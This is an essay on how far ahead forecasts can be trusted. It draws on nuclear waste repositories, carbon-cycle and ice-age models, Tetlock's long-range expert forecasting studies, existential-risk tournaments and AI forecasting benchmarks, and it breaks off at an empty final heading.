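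Regulators once asked for the forecast that the committee thought impossible. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico buries waste from nuclear weapons work in salt about 650 metres underground. EPA's general rules required an estimate of the frequency and consequences of intrusion there over 10,000 years. Around 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which studied the plant's safety for the Energy Department, asked sixteen outside experts to imagine the societies that might live near the site. They worked in four teams of four and included physicists, social scientists, a lawyer and a historian. One was Gregory Benford, a physicist who also writes science fiction. Detlof von Winterfeldt, one of the organisers, later reviewed the literature on intrusion for the Academy's committee.

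Each team described several possible futures, gave each one a probability, and then estimated how likely people were to break into the repository by accident. In its simplest form the calculation is

P(intrusion) = the sum, over all the futures, of P(future) × P(intrusion | future).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team gives steady progress a probability of 0.5, a collapse that wipes out all records 0.3, and long stagnation 0.2. If the chance of intrusion is 0.02 under progress, 0.2 under collapse and 0.05 under stagnation, the overall chance is 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.08. Another team that swapped the probabilities of progress and collapse would get about 0.12. The real teams had no record of industrial societies over past ten-thousand-year periods, so they couldn't check whose estimate was nearer the truth.

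The four teams gave different numbers and also divided up the future differently. All of them estimated the chance of intrusion, but only some gave separate probabilities for particular kinds, such as drilling or tunnelling. Their answers are therefore hard to compare, and averaging them would suggest that the teams agreed more about the question than they did.

Sandia then asked a second panel how to warn people away. Its thirteen members, in two teams, included the astronomer Frank Drake, the linguist Frederick Newmeyer, the architect Michael Brill and the artist Jon Lomberg, as well as anthropologists and materials scientists. They agreed that the site should be marked, with messages in several languages and in pictures, and with materials not worth stealing. One team sketched fields of huge stone thorns to make the place feel dangerous. The panel expected any markers to become less effective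 over time, and thought their effectiveness would depend largely on who was digging and how advanced their technology was.

EPA stipulated the drilling rate here too. The Energy Department must assume that people will go on drilling at the average rate of the past hundred years in the surrounding basin, which is rich in oil and gas. In its 1996 application, this came to about 47 holes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. In its 2019 application, after an oil boom, it came to about 99. The rate the department had to assume for the next 10,000 years had roughly doubled in 23 years. EPA intended the rate as a convention, so this doesn't prove that anyone made a bad forecast, but it suggests that a forecast based on the 1996 rate would have been wrong.

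People also caused the plant's first serious surprise. In 2014, fifteen years after the plant opened, a drum burst underground because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The plant stopped taking waste for about three years. The accident doesn't contradict the long-term assessment, which covers the time after the plant permanently closes. The salt behaved much as geologists expected.

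### A place where little happens

Finland has come closest to burying its spent fuel permanently. On 22 October 2026, its government gave the company Posiva a licence to operate Onkalo, a repository in the bedrock at Olkiluoto on the west coast. Onkalo is the only spent fuel repository in the world with an operating licence. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the licence allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Burial cannot start until the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, inspects the facility, and Posiva has given no start date. Posiva expects burial to continue until the 2120s. The company will then fill in and close the tunnels, and the state will take over responsibility for the fuel.

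Finland's repository for used nuclear fuel is meant to contain the fuel for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). Each canister will rest about 430 metres down, surrounded by bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and so slows the movement of water. Posiva chose the site because the rock is stable and lets very little water through, and earthquakes are rare, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026). It then dug down to test the rock at the depth where the canisters would go. Posiva's engineers also developed a method for judging which parts of the rock were suitable, according to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*.

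The designers looked for a place where very little happens and then arranged for even less to happen there, so they needed no special gift for seeing into the future. Someone forecasting the effects of a constitution, a religion or a new technology can't do the same, because these things affect the future through people, who react to them.

Deep in the rock there is almost no oxygen to corrode the copper, but some bacteria produce sulphide, which can also corrode it. According to Space Daily's *The 100,000-year plan for Finland's and Sweden's nuclear waste turns on something* (2026), the whole plan depends on how much sulphide they will produce. That may be overstated, but the allowance for corrosion is only 50 nanometres a year over a million years, so even a small error in the predicted chemistry could matter. Posiva also changed the type of clay while the regulator, STUK, was reviewing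 its application. STUK's December 2025 notice, *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, said that the most important remaining uncertainties were about proving long-term safety, and that STUK had yet to assess the new clay's effect. By August 2026 STUK was satisfied that the facility met the legal requirements.

If the forecast for Onkalo is right, it comes close to a confident prediction that an act will make a good difference in the very distant future. Tarsney said there were no easy examples of such predictions. The alternative is to leave the fuel at the surface, where someone has to guard it and replace the containers. Nobody can calculate the radiation doses from surface storage over 100,000 years, because they depend on the whole history of Finland and its neighbours. But if a buried canister harms nobody, surface storage can't be safer,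 and it could be much worse. This conclusion doesn't require a forecast of politics, but it does assume that future people won't badly want the fuel back.

However, a repository succeeds if it has had no effect on anyone after a hundred thousand years. It can spare future people one particular harm but has almost no influence on how they live, whereas someone who hopes to choose the far future wants to have large effects.

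### A number that nobody can check

Nobody alive today will learn whether the dose in the year 500,000 was 2 millirem. The Academy's committee conceded that experiments can't directly confirm predictions over such long periods, but it thought scientists could still justify such predictions, within limits. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette criticised this kind of risk assessment in "Science Versus Educated Guessing", and Fri replied with "Guessing Is Not the Point" (both cited in Shrader-Frechette 1997).

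Defenders of the method can say that a regulator doesn't need the right dose, only good reason to think that it is below the limit. On the 2008 figures, the true dose beyond 10,000 years could be fifty times the calculated one and still be legal. But the calculations have not been steady. In its 2002 environmental impact statement, the Energy Department put the peak average dose at about 150 millirem a year. Six years later, with new models, new data and some changes to the design, the estimate was about 2 millirem, lower by a factor of 75. The second calculation may well be the better one, but a revision larger than the safety margin makes that margin look less generous.

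The calculations are more useful for rejecting a bad design than for proving one safe. If the processes the analysts included are enough to push the dose over the limit, the engineers know they have to change something. If the dose comes out low, the repository may be safe, or the analysts may have left out a process. Engineers can also test parts of the forecast separately, by measuring corrosion, dating groundwater and watching how the clay behaves when it gets wet.

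Finland has left room for more such testing. Posiva must give STUK an updated long-term safety case within ten years of the licence, and further reviews will follow while the repository operates. If the clay or the copper does worse than expected, Posiva can change the design for the canisters it hasn't yet buried. But the repository will operate for only a hundred years and has to last at least 100,000, so these checks can catch only mistakes that appear early.

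## Fossil carbon: known effects on ice ages, unknown value

Burning fuel is one of the few everyday acts whose effects are well understood over as long a time as the canisters at Onkalo have to last. Burning a 50-litre tank of petrol adds about 115 kg of carbon dioxide to the air. According to the usual models of the carbon cycle, once the ocean has absorbed its share, the air will still hold 23 to 40 kg more than it otherwise would, and about 6 kg more in 100,000 years.

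### Why some of the carbon stays in the air

*Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009) compared nine carbon-cycle models by simulating a sudden release of 1,000 or 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. The larger amount is roughly the carbon in all the fossil fuel in the ground. In the simulations, the ocean absorbed most of the carbon within 200 to 2,000 years, but 20 to 35 per cent stayed in the air.

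The chemistry of seawater limits how much the ocean can take. Carbon dioxide reacts with carbonate ions in the water to form bicarbonate:

CO₂ + CO₃²⁻ + H₂O → 2 HCO₃⁻

Each molecule of carbon dioxide uses up one carbonate ion, so the ocean absorbs less as its carbonate runs down. That is why about 35 per cent of the larger release stayed in the air, compared with about 20 per cent of the smaller one. This remainder would stay there for ever if nothing else reacted with it.

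Over the next 3,000 to 7,000 years, however, the more acidic water dissolves chalky shells on the sea floor. This restores some of the carbonate, so the ocean can absorb more carbon dioxide. The last of the carbon is removed only as rain dissolves rocks such as granite. Rivers carry the dissolved calcium to the sea, where it combines with the carbon to form shells and reefs. Rocks weather faster on a hotter planet and take up more carbon dioxide (UC Riverside, 2025), which cools the planet again. The process works like a thermostat, but it takes hundreds of thousands of years.

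The slowest process largely determines the average. Suppose that a tenth of the carbon waits for the rocks, and that the rocks take about 100,000 years to remove it. That tenth alone adds

0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000 years

to the average lifetime, which Archer and colleagues put at 12,000 to 14,000 years. If the rocks take 400,000 years, the average is about 45,000. The geological record supports a slow recovery. About 55 million years ago, a sudden release of carbon warmed the planet, and the carbon cycle needed some 150,000 years to return to normal.

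In its 1990 summary for policymakers, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave carbon dioxide a lifetime of 50 to 200 years. This was the time the ocean needs to absorb its share, and it left out the carbon that stays in the air afterward. In later reports the IPCC lowered the bottom of the range to five years, probably because a single molecule soon leaves the air, although another usually replaces it. Carbon-cycle researchers had largely agreed that some of the carbon would stay in the air much longer, but many people came to think of global warming as a problem lasting about a century.

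The forecast for the driver also leaves out what happens if the driver stays at home. Petrol then becomes very slightly cheaper, and somebody else may burn some of what the driver would have used. Even if they burn it fifty years later, the air in 100,000 years will be almost exactly the same, because over such periods it depends almost entirely on the total carbon emitted. So the driver's choice makes a lasting difference only if staying at home keeps some of the carbon in the ground for good, and chemistry can't predict whether it will.

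### How the orbit starts an ice age

Northern ice sheets grow when summers are too cool to melt the winter's snow. The snow reflects sunlight and cools the land further, so more of it survives the next summer. *Distinct roles for precession, obliquity, and eccentricity in Pleistocene 100-kyr glacial cycles* (Barker, Lisiecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the astronomical changes behind this growth. The tilt of the Earth's axis varies over about 41,000 years. The axis also wobbles, so the season in which the Earth is closest to the Sun changes over a cycle of about 21,000 years. The orbit becomes more and less circular in cycles of roughly 100,000 and 400,000 years. When it is nearly circular, the wobble has little effect because the Earth's distance from the Sun hardly changes during the year.

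Carbon dioxide matters as well, since a warmer atmosphere needs a weaker summer Sun before ice can spread. In 2016 Andrey Ganopolski and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research used a climate model to work out how the two combine. Christine Kaufhold, Ganopolski and others use this version of the result in *Timing of a future glaciation in view of anthropogenic climate change* (2025):

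critical CO₂ = 280 × e^((465 − S) / 75)

Here S is the strongest summer sunlight at 65 degrees north, in watts per square metre, and the answer is in parts per million. Ice sheets start to grow if the air holds less carbon dioxide than the critical amount. For today's orbit that is about 235 parts per million. The air held about 280 before industry and holds more than 420 now. In about 170,000 years the summer Sun will be some 24 watts weaker than today, and the critical amount will be

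235 × e^(24/75) ≈ 325.

By this formula, the present warm period should be long, because the Earth's orbit is nearly circular and will favour ice only weakly for a long time. Ganopolski's team calculated in 2016 that the next ice age would begin in about 50,000 years without emissions, and that total emissions of 1,000 to 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon would postpone it by at least another 100,000 years.

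### How far the forecasts agree

Talento and Ganopolski (2021), in *Reduced-complexity model for the impact of anthropogenic CO2 emissions*, extended the forecast to a million years using three equations, for ice volume, carbon dioxide and temperature. They fitted the model to the past 800,000 years, and the best version closely matched the record of ice volume, with a correlation of 0.86. In the model, the climate took half a million years to return to its natural course even after emissions of 500 billion tonnes. With emissions of 3,000 billion tonnes, the world was still half a degree warmer after half a million years than it was before industry.

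Kaufhold and colleagues got a much shorter delay from a more detailed model. The table compares the two.

| Total carbon emitted (billion tonnes) | Talento and Ganopolski | Kaufhold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ice age begins in about 50,000 years | About 50,000 years |
| 500 | Very unlikely within 120,000 years | About 50,000 years |
| 1,000 | Very unlikely within 500,000 years | About 100,000 years |
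| 3,000 | 600,000 years or later | About 170,000 years |

Ganopolski worked on both studies, and their results differ mainly because they assume different volcanic emissions of carbon dioxide. Over the long run, these emissions have to balance what rocks remove. Talento and Ganopolski assumed that the two were in balance just before industry began, and admitted that this was a very strong assumption. Kaufhold's team pointed out that most of the past million years were colder, so rocks probably removed less carbon on average than they do now. The team therefore set volcanic emissions about 20 per cent lower, which makes carbon dioxide drift slowly downward in their model and the ice return sooner. Their reasoning seems better, but nobody has measured volcanic emissions or removal by rocks well enough to settle the matter.

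The 2021 forecast had another weakness, which is that a model can reproduce the past very well and still be little use for predicting a future unlike it. One parameter sets how strongly carbon dioxide holds back the ice, and versions of the model with values from 31 to 1,279 fit the past 800,000 years about equally well. The air never held as much carbon dioxide in that time as it does now, so the record couldn't be used to tell which value was right. Talento and Ganopolski kept only the 29 versions with a value of 150 or less, to stay near the 2016 model. With 500 billion tonnes of emissions, these versions gave a next full ice age around 200,000 years away, while most of those with higher values gave 700,000 or even 900,000 years.

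Humanity has already emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon and would pass 1,000 billion around 2070 if emissions follow a middling path. In both studies, the second 500 billion tonnes makes a large difference to the ice, but at different times. In Kaufhold's model, it determines whether ice sheets are spreading 55,000 years from now. In the 2021 model, there is no ice at that date either way, and the difference appears between 200,000 and 350,000 years from now. We therefore can't yet tell whether these emissions will affect a particular period.

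Researchers disagree about when the next ice age would start even without emissions. Barker's team concluded from the shape of past ice ages that their timing was largely predictable from Earth's orbit. They think a decline in the tilt of Earth's axis starts an ice age. On that basis, a project summary of *Distinct roles* puts the next start at 7,700 years from now, plus or minus 3,400, and UC Santa Barbara's *A Predictable Pattern for Earth's Climate Changes* rounds this to about 10,000. The Potsdam models give five times as long. The team's rule fits 900,000 years of evidence, but it may not hold for an orbit as circular as today's, and the stated margin of error doesn't include that possibility.

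Another 2025 study raises the possibility that large emissions eventually cool the planet. A warmer ocean can bury more carbon in the remains of plankton, and this burial may respond faster than the rocks do. UC Riverside's *How Earth's 'thermostat' can malfunction, flipping global warming into ice-age level cooling* (2025) reports simulations in which the temperature fell more than 6°C below its starting point in some scenarios. The simulations explore how the Earth can behave and don't show that it will cool this way this time. But most of the models behind the ice-age forecasts leave out this process, which could change the direction of the effect as well as its date.

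### The horizon of the orbit

Lorraine Lisiecki, one of Barker's co-authors, told Euronews (2025) that the natural cycles over tens of thousands of years are "largely predictable and not random or chaotic". Over much longer periods, however, the planets' orbits are chaotic, which means that a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially.

The French astronomer Jacques Laskar showed in 1989 that the inner planets move in this way. In his calculations an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years:

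error after t million years ≈ error now × 10^(t/10)

Suppose we measure the Earth's position wrong by 15 metres. After 100,000 years the error is still about 15 metres, and after ten million years it is 150 metres. After 100 million years it is 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Measuring the position ten thousand times better, to within 1.5 millimetres, would extend the forecast by only 40 million years.

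Asteroids bring the practical limit nearer. Laskar and his colleagues found in 2011 that Ceres and Vesta, two large asteroids, pass close to each other and to other bodies, which makes their paths unpredictable within about 400,000 years. Because they pull slightly on the planets, nobody can calculate the shape of the Earth's orbit more than about 60 million years ahead, however good the measurements are. That is still hundreds of times longer than the ice-age forecasts need, and volcanoes, rocks and plankton make those forecasts go wrong much earlier.

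### Species that don't come back

The effects of extinction last longer than the carbon. In 2018 Matt Davis, Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning estimated how long evolution would need to replace the mammals that people are wiping out. They measured diversity by adding up the lengths of the branches on the evolutionary tree. By this measure, losing the aardvark, which has no close living relatives, would remove tens of millions of years of separate evolution, while losing one of two very similar mice would remove far less.

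They assumed that extinctions continue for another 50 years and then fall back to their natural rate. Even then, mammals would need 3 to 5 million years to regain today's diversity, and 5 to 7 million to regain what they had before modern humans. The assumption is optimistic, so recovery could take longer. The estimate covers only the amount of diversity. Nobody can say which animals will evolve, or whether people will leave them room to evolve.

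The forecast is simpler for a single species than for carbon. If aardvarks die out, there will be none in a million years unless someone recreates them. If people save the species now, it may still die out long before then, since a mammal species typically lasts only about a million years. The effect of saving it therefore shrinks with time, although species descended from it could prolong part of that effect.

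### Whether a later ice age is a good thing

Even if researchers settled the date of the next ice age exactly, they still couldn't say whether people should want to delay it. A delay could be a benefit, because in the last ice age, ice more than a kilometre thick covered the places where Montreal and Stockholm now stand. But an ice age comes on slowly. According to Live Science's *Next ice age would hit Earth in 11,000 years*, the ice sheets would take another 80,000 to 90,000 years to reach their greatest extent, so few people would have to move in any one lifetime. The sea would also fall by about 120 metres and uncover a lot of land.

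Ice ages have also done some good. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who worked on the 2016 model, says in *Human-made climate change may be suppressing the next ice age* (2016) that we owe our fertile soil to the last one. Someone living in the north before it would have been very unlikely to foresee that benefit to a future Germany. Extinctions can also have benefits that are hard to foresee, on a larger scale. The extinction that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago made room for the mammals from which we descend.

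The value of a delay also depends on who is alive at the time. If people in 50,000 years have advanced technology, they could probably keep the ice away by releasing a warming gas themselves, and our emissions will have helped them little. If no people are left, only other animals might benefit. The delay matters most if many people live in the north and can't control the climate. Nobody has good evidence for how likely that is.

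Even someone who is sure that the next ice age would be terrible has no strong reason to burn more fuel now. The carbon would first cause thousands of years of heat and rising seas, and Kaufhold and colleagues find that emissions above 1,000 billion tonnes melt the Greenland ice sheet. Gary Shaffer, a climate modeller, proposed in 2009 that humanity limit its emissions now and save some fossil fuel to burn when Earth's orbit next favours an ice age. His plan shows that preventing an ice age does not require burning more now, though it is hard to believe that any institution could guard the fuel for tens of thousands of years.

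### Why governments banned one gas and not the other

People foresaw the near-term effects of carbon dioxide early enough to act. Scientists advising President Johnson warned in 1965 that it could measurably change the climate by 2000. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the amount in the atmosphere would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that later research narrowed. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Since then the world's annual emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent.

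Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, later tightened it, and, in contrast to fossil carbon, have ended about 99 per cent of the production of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. They did this without perfect foresight, since the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985, had surprised almost everyone.

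Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, compared the two problems in 2007, using published estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits to the United States. The Montreal Protocol would cost it 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of 3,575 billion, or 1,363 billion if no other country joined. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, would cost 325 billion and bring benefits of 12 billion. On these figures, the United States would gain from banning CFCs whatever other countries did, but would lose from cutting carbon dioxide even if they kept their promises.

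The Kyoto figures are open to dispute because they rest on early estimates of climate damage that many economists now consider too low. Such calculations also discount later harms. At 3 per cent a year, a trillion dollars of damage in a thousand years is valued at about 15 cents today, so an ice age in 50,000 years counts for almost nothing. Still, governments acted much as one would expect from the figures. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew.

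CFCs were cheaper to give up than fossil fuels largely because they had substitutes. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and for most of the past century nothing could replace them at a similar price. The Montreal negotiators also gave countries incentives to join by restricting CFC trade with those that stayed out and, in 1990, setting up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Kyoto set no limits for developing countries and had no comparable penalty for staying out.

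Costs can change faster than treaties do. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. Where clean power is the cheapest choice, a country gains by switching to it whatever its rivals do, just as the United States gained by banning CFCs. If enough countries switch, much of the second 500 billion tonnes of carbon may stay in the ground, and the next ice age may come earlier than it otherwise would, without anyone having chosen its timing.

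## Expert forecasts: how accuracy falls over decades

How much carbon stays in the ground will depend on what voters, companies and governments do, and nobody has equations that predict this. People still forecast such things all the time, and a few researchers have checked how accurate they are. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who advised or commented on politics for a living to put probabilities on events over the next few years, which he later compared with what happened. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, 284 experts had taken part.

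The book is best known for the line that the average expert did about as well as a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock thinks readers have made too much of it. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) sums up the results. Experts struggled to beat people from other fields and, on changes of leader, policy and the economy, a rule that simply projects past frequencies. But they did better than random guessing. Their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, faster on some subjects and in some regions than in others.

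Most of those forecasts covered no more than the next five years. People sometimes cite the book as proof that expert accuracy declines towards chance within five years. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that accuracy did fall towards chance, but by less than he had assumed.

### Bombs and borders

Tetlock had also asked a few people to make forecasts 25 years ahead, and he could score their answers in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 another 34 people answered the same kind of question, along with 40 questions about whether a country's borders would move or part of it would break away. Tetlock's team chose these subjects because they change slowly. A fair test could not use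 questions nobody could answer, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, or questions with obvious answers, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb.

The team counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally. That gave 15 experts on nuclear weapons across the two years and 9 on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. The forecasters had to work through roughly a country a minute.

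The team scored them with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 0.9 chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. The first is to predict that nothing will change. The second is to predict, for every country, the average rate of change that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

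| Subject and years ahead | "No change" | True average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts forecast well even 25 years ahead. Expertise did not improve forecasts about borders, where errors grew two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

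*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same team's reply to three commentators, shows that the experts were pessimistic about particular countries getting the bomb, rather than about all of them. On average, they gave North Korea a 0.72 chance of getting it within 25 years, against 0.52 from the generalists, but gave Saudi Arabia only 0.06, against 0.14. Accuracy can be measured by how often forecasts gave a country that got the bomb a higher probability than one that didn't. Guessing would succeed half the time. The experts ranked such pairs correctly 98 per cent of the time at five years and 97 per cent at 25, while the generalists fell from 93 to 89 per cent. On borders, accuracy by the same measure fell from 86 to 75 per cent.

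Daniel Treisman, a political scientist and one of the commentators, suggested that the difference comes from how regular the causes are. A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to go through known steps, and a specialist can check how far it has got, whereas borders move for many different local reasons. Treisman also found that the effect of economic development on democracy was more predictable over the long term than the short. That makes sense if development acts slowly and its effect takes decades to stand out from the short-term changes caused by coups and elections.

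These findings rest on little evidence. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the team had picked questions that gave forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. We also can't rerun history to see how much luck affected the scores. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 0.05, and the other forecasters put it at 0.13. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the same forecasts would have given the experts a worse score than the others over the 10- and 25-year questions, 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

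The team extended the results by fitting a curve to the scores:

score after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^−β)

The data set the two constants: α is the time at which the score reaches 0.5, and β controls how sharply it climbs. On this curve, forecasts about borders become no better than saying "fifty-fifty" soon after 50 years, while nuclear experts still beat that standard after 100. So the horizon, the distance beyond which a forecast is no better than a guess made without it, would be about half a century for borders. I would not lean on the longer nuclear horizon,

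 because fifty-fifty is an easy standard on that subject. Someone who gave every country on the list the same 12 per cent chance would have scored about 0.10 over 25 years. The curve also climbs towards 1 as time passes, which is the score of a person who is always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who knows nothing can do much better than that by saying 0.5, so the formula must fail somewhere, even if it works for a century.

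### Why the old forecasts don't help much

Libraries are full of old predictions, so researchers could check those instead of waiting 25 years for each new result. Muehlhauser searched for such predictions on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, but was disappointed by what he found.

Many of the predictions are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how often they had to be right to count as reliable. Others are clear enough, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the actual figure was about 370. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources that might have been used to check it covered only people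 aged 15 and over, and the other gave a substantially different total.

Old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half their predictions right is a good record if they gave each a 50 per cent chance, but a terrible one if they gave each 90. Nobody can tell whether the successes were hard or easy without a simple rule to compare them with. The forecasters had little reason to take care, since as far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises later checked the forecasts. Where one method did beat another, the studies were seldom designed to show why. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but it had many of the same problems.

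A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Muehlhauser wanted to know how far to trust his colleagues' forecasts about grants. They write these forecasts quickly, often in loose terms, about things with no past frequency to start from, which makes them very different from Tetlock's questions.

Without a proper record, people argue from famous cases. John Maynard Keynes warned in 1919 that the peace terms imposed on Germany would end in disaster, and many readers think he foresaw the Second World War. Keynes did see a danger, but Tetlock and his colleagues answer that nobody in 1919, however shrewd, could have foreseen the rise of the Nazi party or the policy of appeasing it.

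### Betting on the rest of the century

Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity up to 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as either specialists in subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other.

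The specialists and superforecasters didn't persuade each other. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the plan had been to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' forecasting skill to reach a shared answer.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the participants also answered questions with early deadlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

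The superforecasters and specialists still made some large mistakes. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

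The participants who did best on the early questions disagreed about the late ones, so their accuracy doesn't help us decide whom to believe about extinction. They were no more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate participants. With only 38 questions, all about the first three years, a weak link between accuracy and worry could easily have gone unnoticed. Tetlock's 1997 forecasters don't help either. Over ten years the nuclear experts saw much less risk of nuclear war than the others did, but over a hundred years the two groups gave nearly the same answer, 40 and 42 per cent.

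AI systems have become much better forecasters, but so far only at short range. In a tournament that ran from July to October 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, did worse than the median of the human crowd and no better than someone who answered "50 per cent" every time. By October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, a running test, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A straight-line projection showed models matching superforecasters around the end of 2026. Models released since then are considerably stronger, so that date may be about right. But most of the questions with known answers looked only weeks or months ahead, and none of these systems is old enough to have a ten-year record. Even models that matched superforecasters would share their difficulty in forecasting events as far off as 2100.

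### Forecasting what an act will change

All these tournaments ask what will happen. A person can be good at that and hopeless at foreseeing what difference an action will make.

Suppose that Ann and Ben both give a country a 0.3 chance of building a bomb within ten years, and both think it equally likely that other countries will or won't impose sanctions. Ann thinks that sanctions would lower the chance from 0.4 to 0.2. Ben thinks that they would anger the government and raise it from 0.2 to 0.4. For each of them the overall chance is

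0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3,

so they get the same Brier score whatever happens, and they give opposite advice. Watching what follows the sanctions won't easily settle the matter, because governments tend to impose sanctions on the countries that are already closest to a bomb. Paul Poast, another of the commentators on Tetlock's study, made a similar complaint: a policymaker gets little from the bare probability that Iran will go nuclear, and would much rather know what could raise or lower it.

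In "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), the economists David Bernard and Eva Vivalt ask how far ahead people can forecast. *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an entry in an essay competition about the book, reports their view that nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data hinder forecasts over decades or centuries. Both problems are worse when forecasting the effects of an action than when forecasting events, because the data never show what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

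A randomised trial comes close to showing what would have happened without an intervention. For example, researchers decide by lot who gets a cash grant, then compare those people with the ones who miss out. But measuring twenty-year effects this way takes twenty years, so economists try to predict the late effects from the early ones, using a method called the surrogate index. They first work out how early outcomes go with later ones in a different group of people, whose lives they can follow for a long time. They then use that pattern to predict later outcomes for both halves of the trial and take the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra year of school goes with 8 per cent more income at the age of 30. If a grant keeps children in school for half a year longer, economists would predict a 4 per cent rise in their income at that age.

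Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Wang tested the method on nine long-run trials in poorer countries by comparing its predictions with the trials' eventual results. Bernard used eight of these trials in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* to measure how fast such predictions get worse. The eight included trials of cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, psychotherapy in Pakistan, and a deworming programme in Kenya whose effects researchers followed for twenty years. The method underestimated the benefits by 0.047 standard deviations on average, and he corrected for that.

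The long-range questions people ask may be easier than the short-range ones, because people avoid asking what they have no hope of answering. Bernard avoided this problem by comparing predictions of the same result made at different times. For instance, he could predict the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data, and again from six. The squared error grew by only 0.0009 for each additional year between prediction and result. At that rate, it would take more than two centuries to reach 0.2. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are consistent with error that doesn't grow at all or that grows three times as fast as estimated.

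### How much to believe a distant forecast

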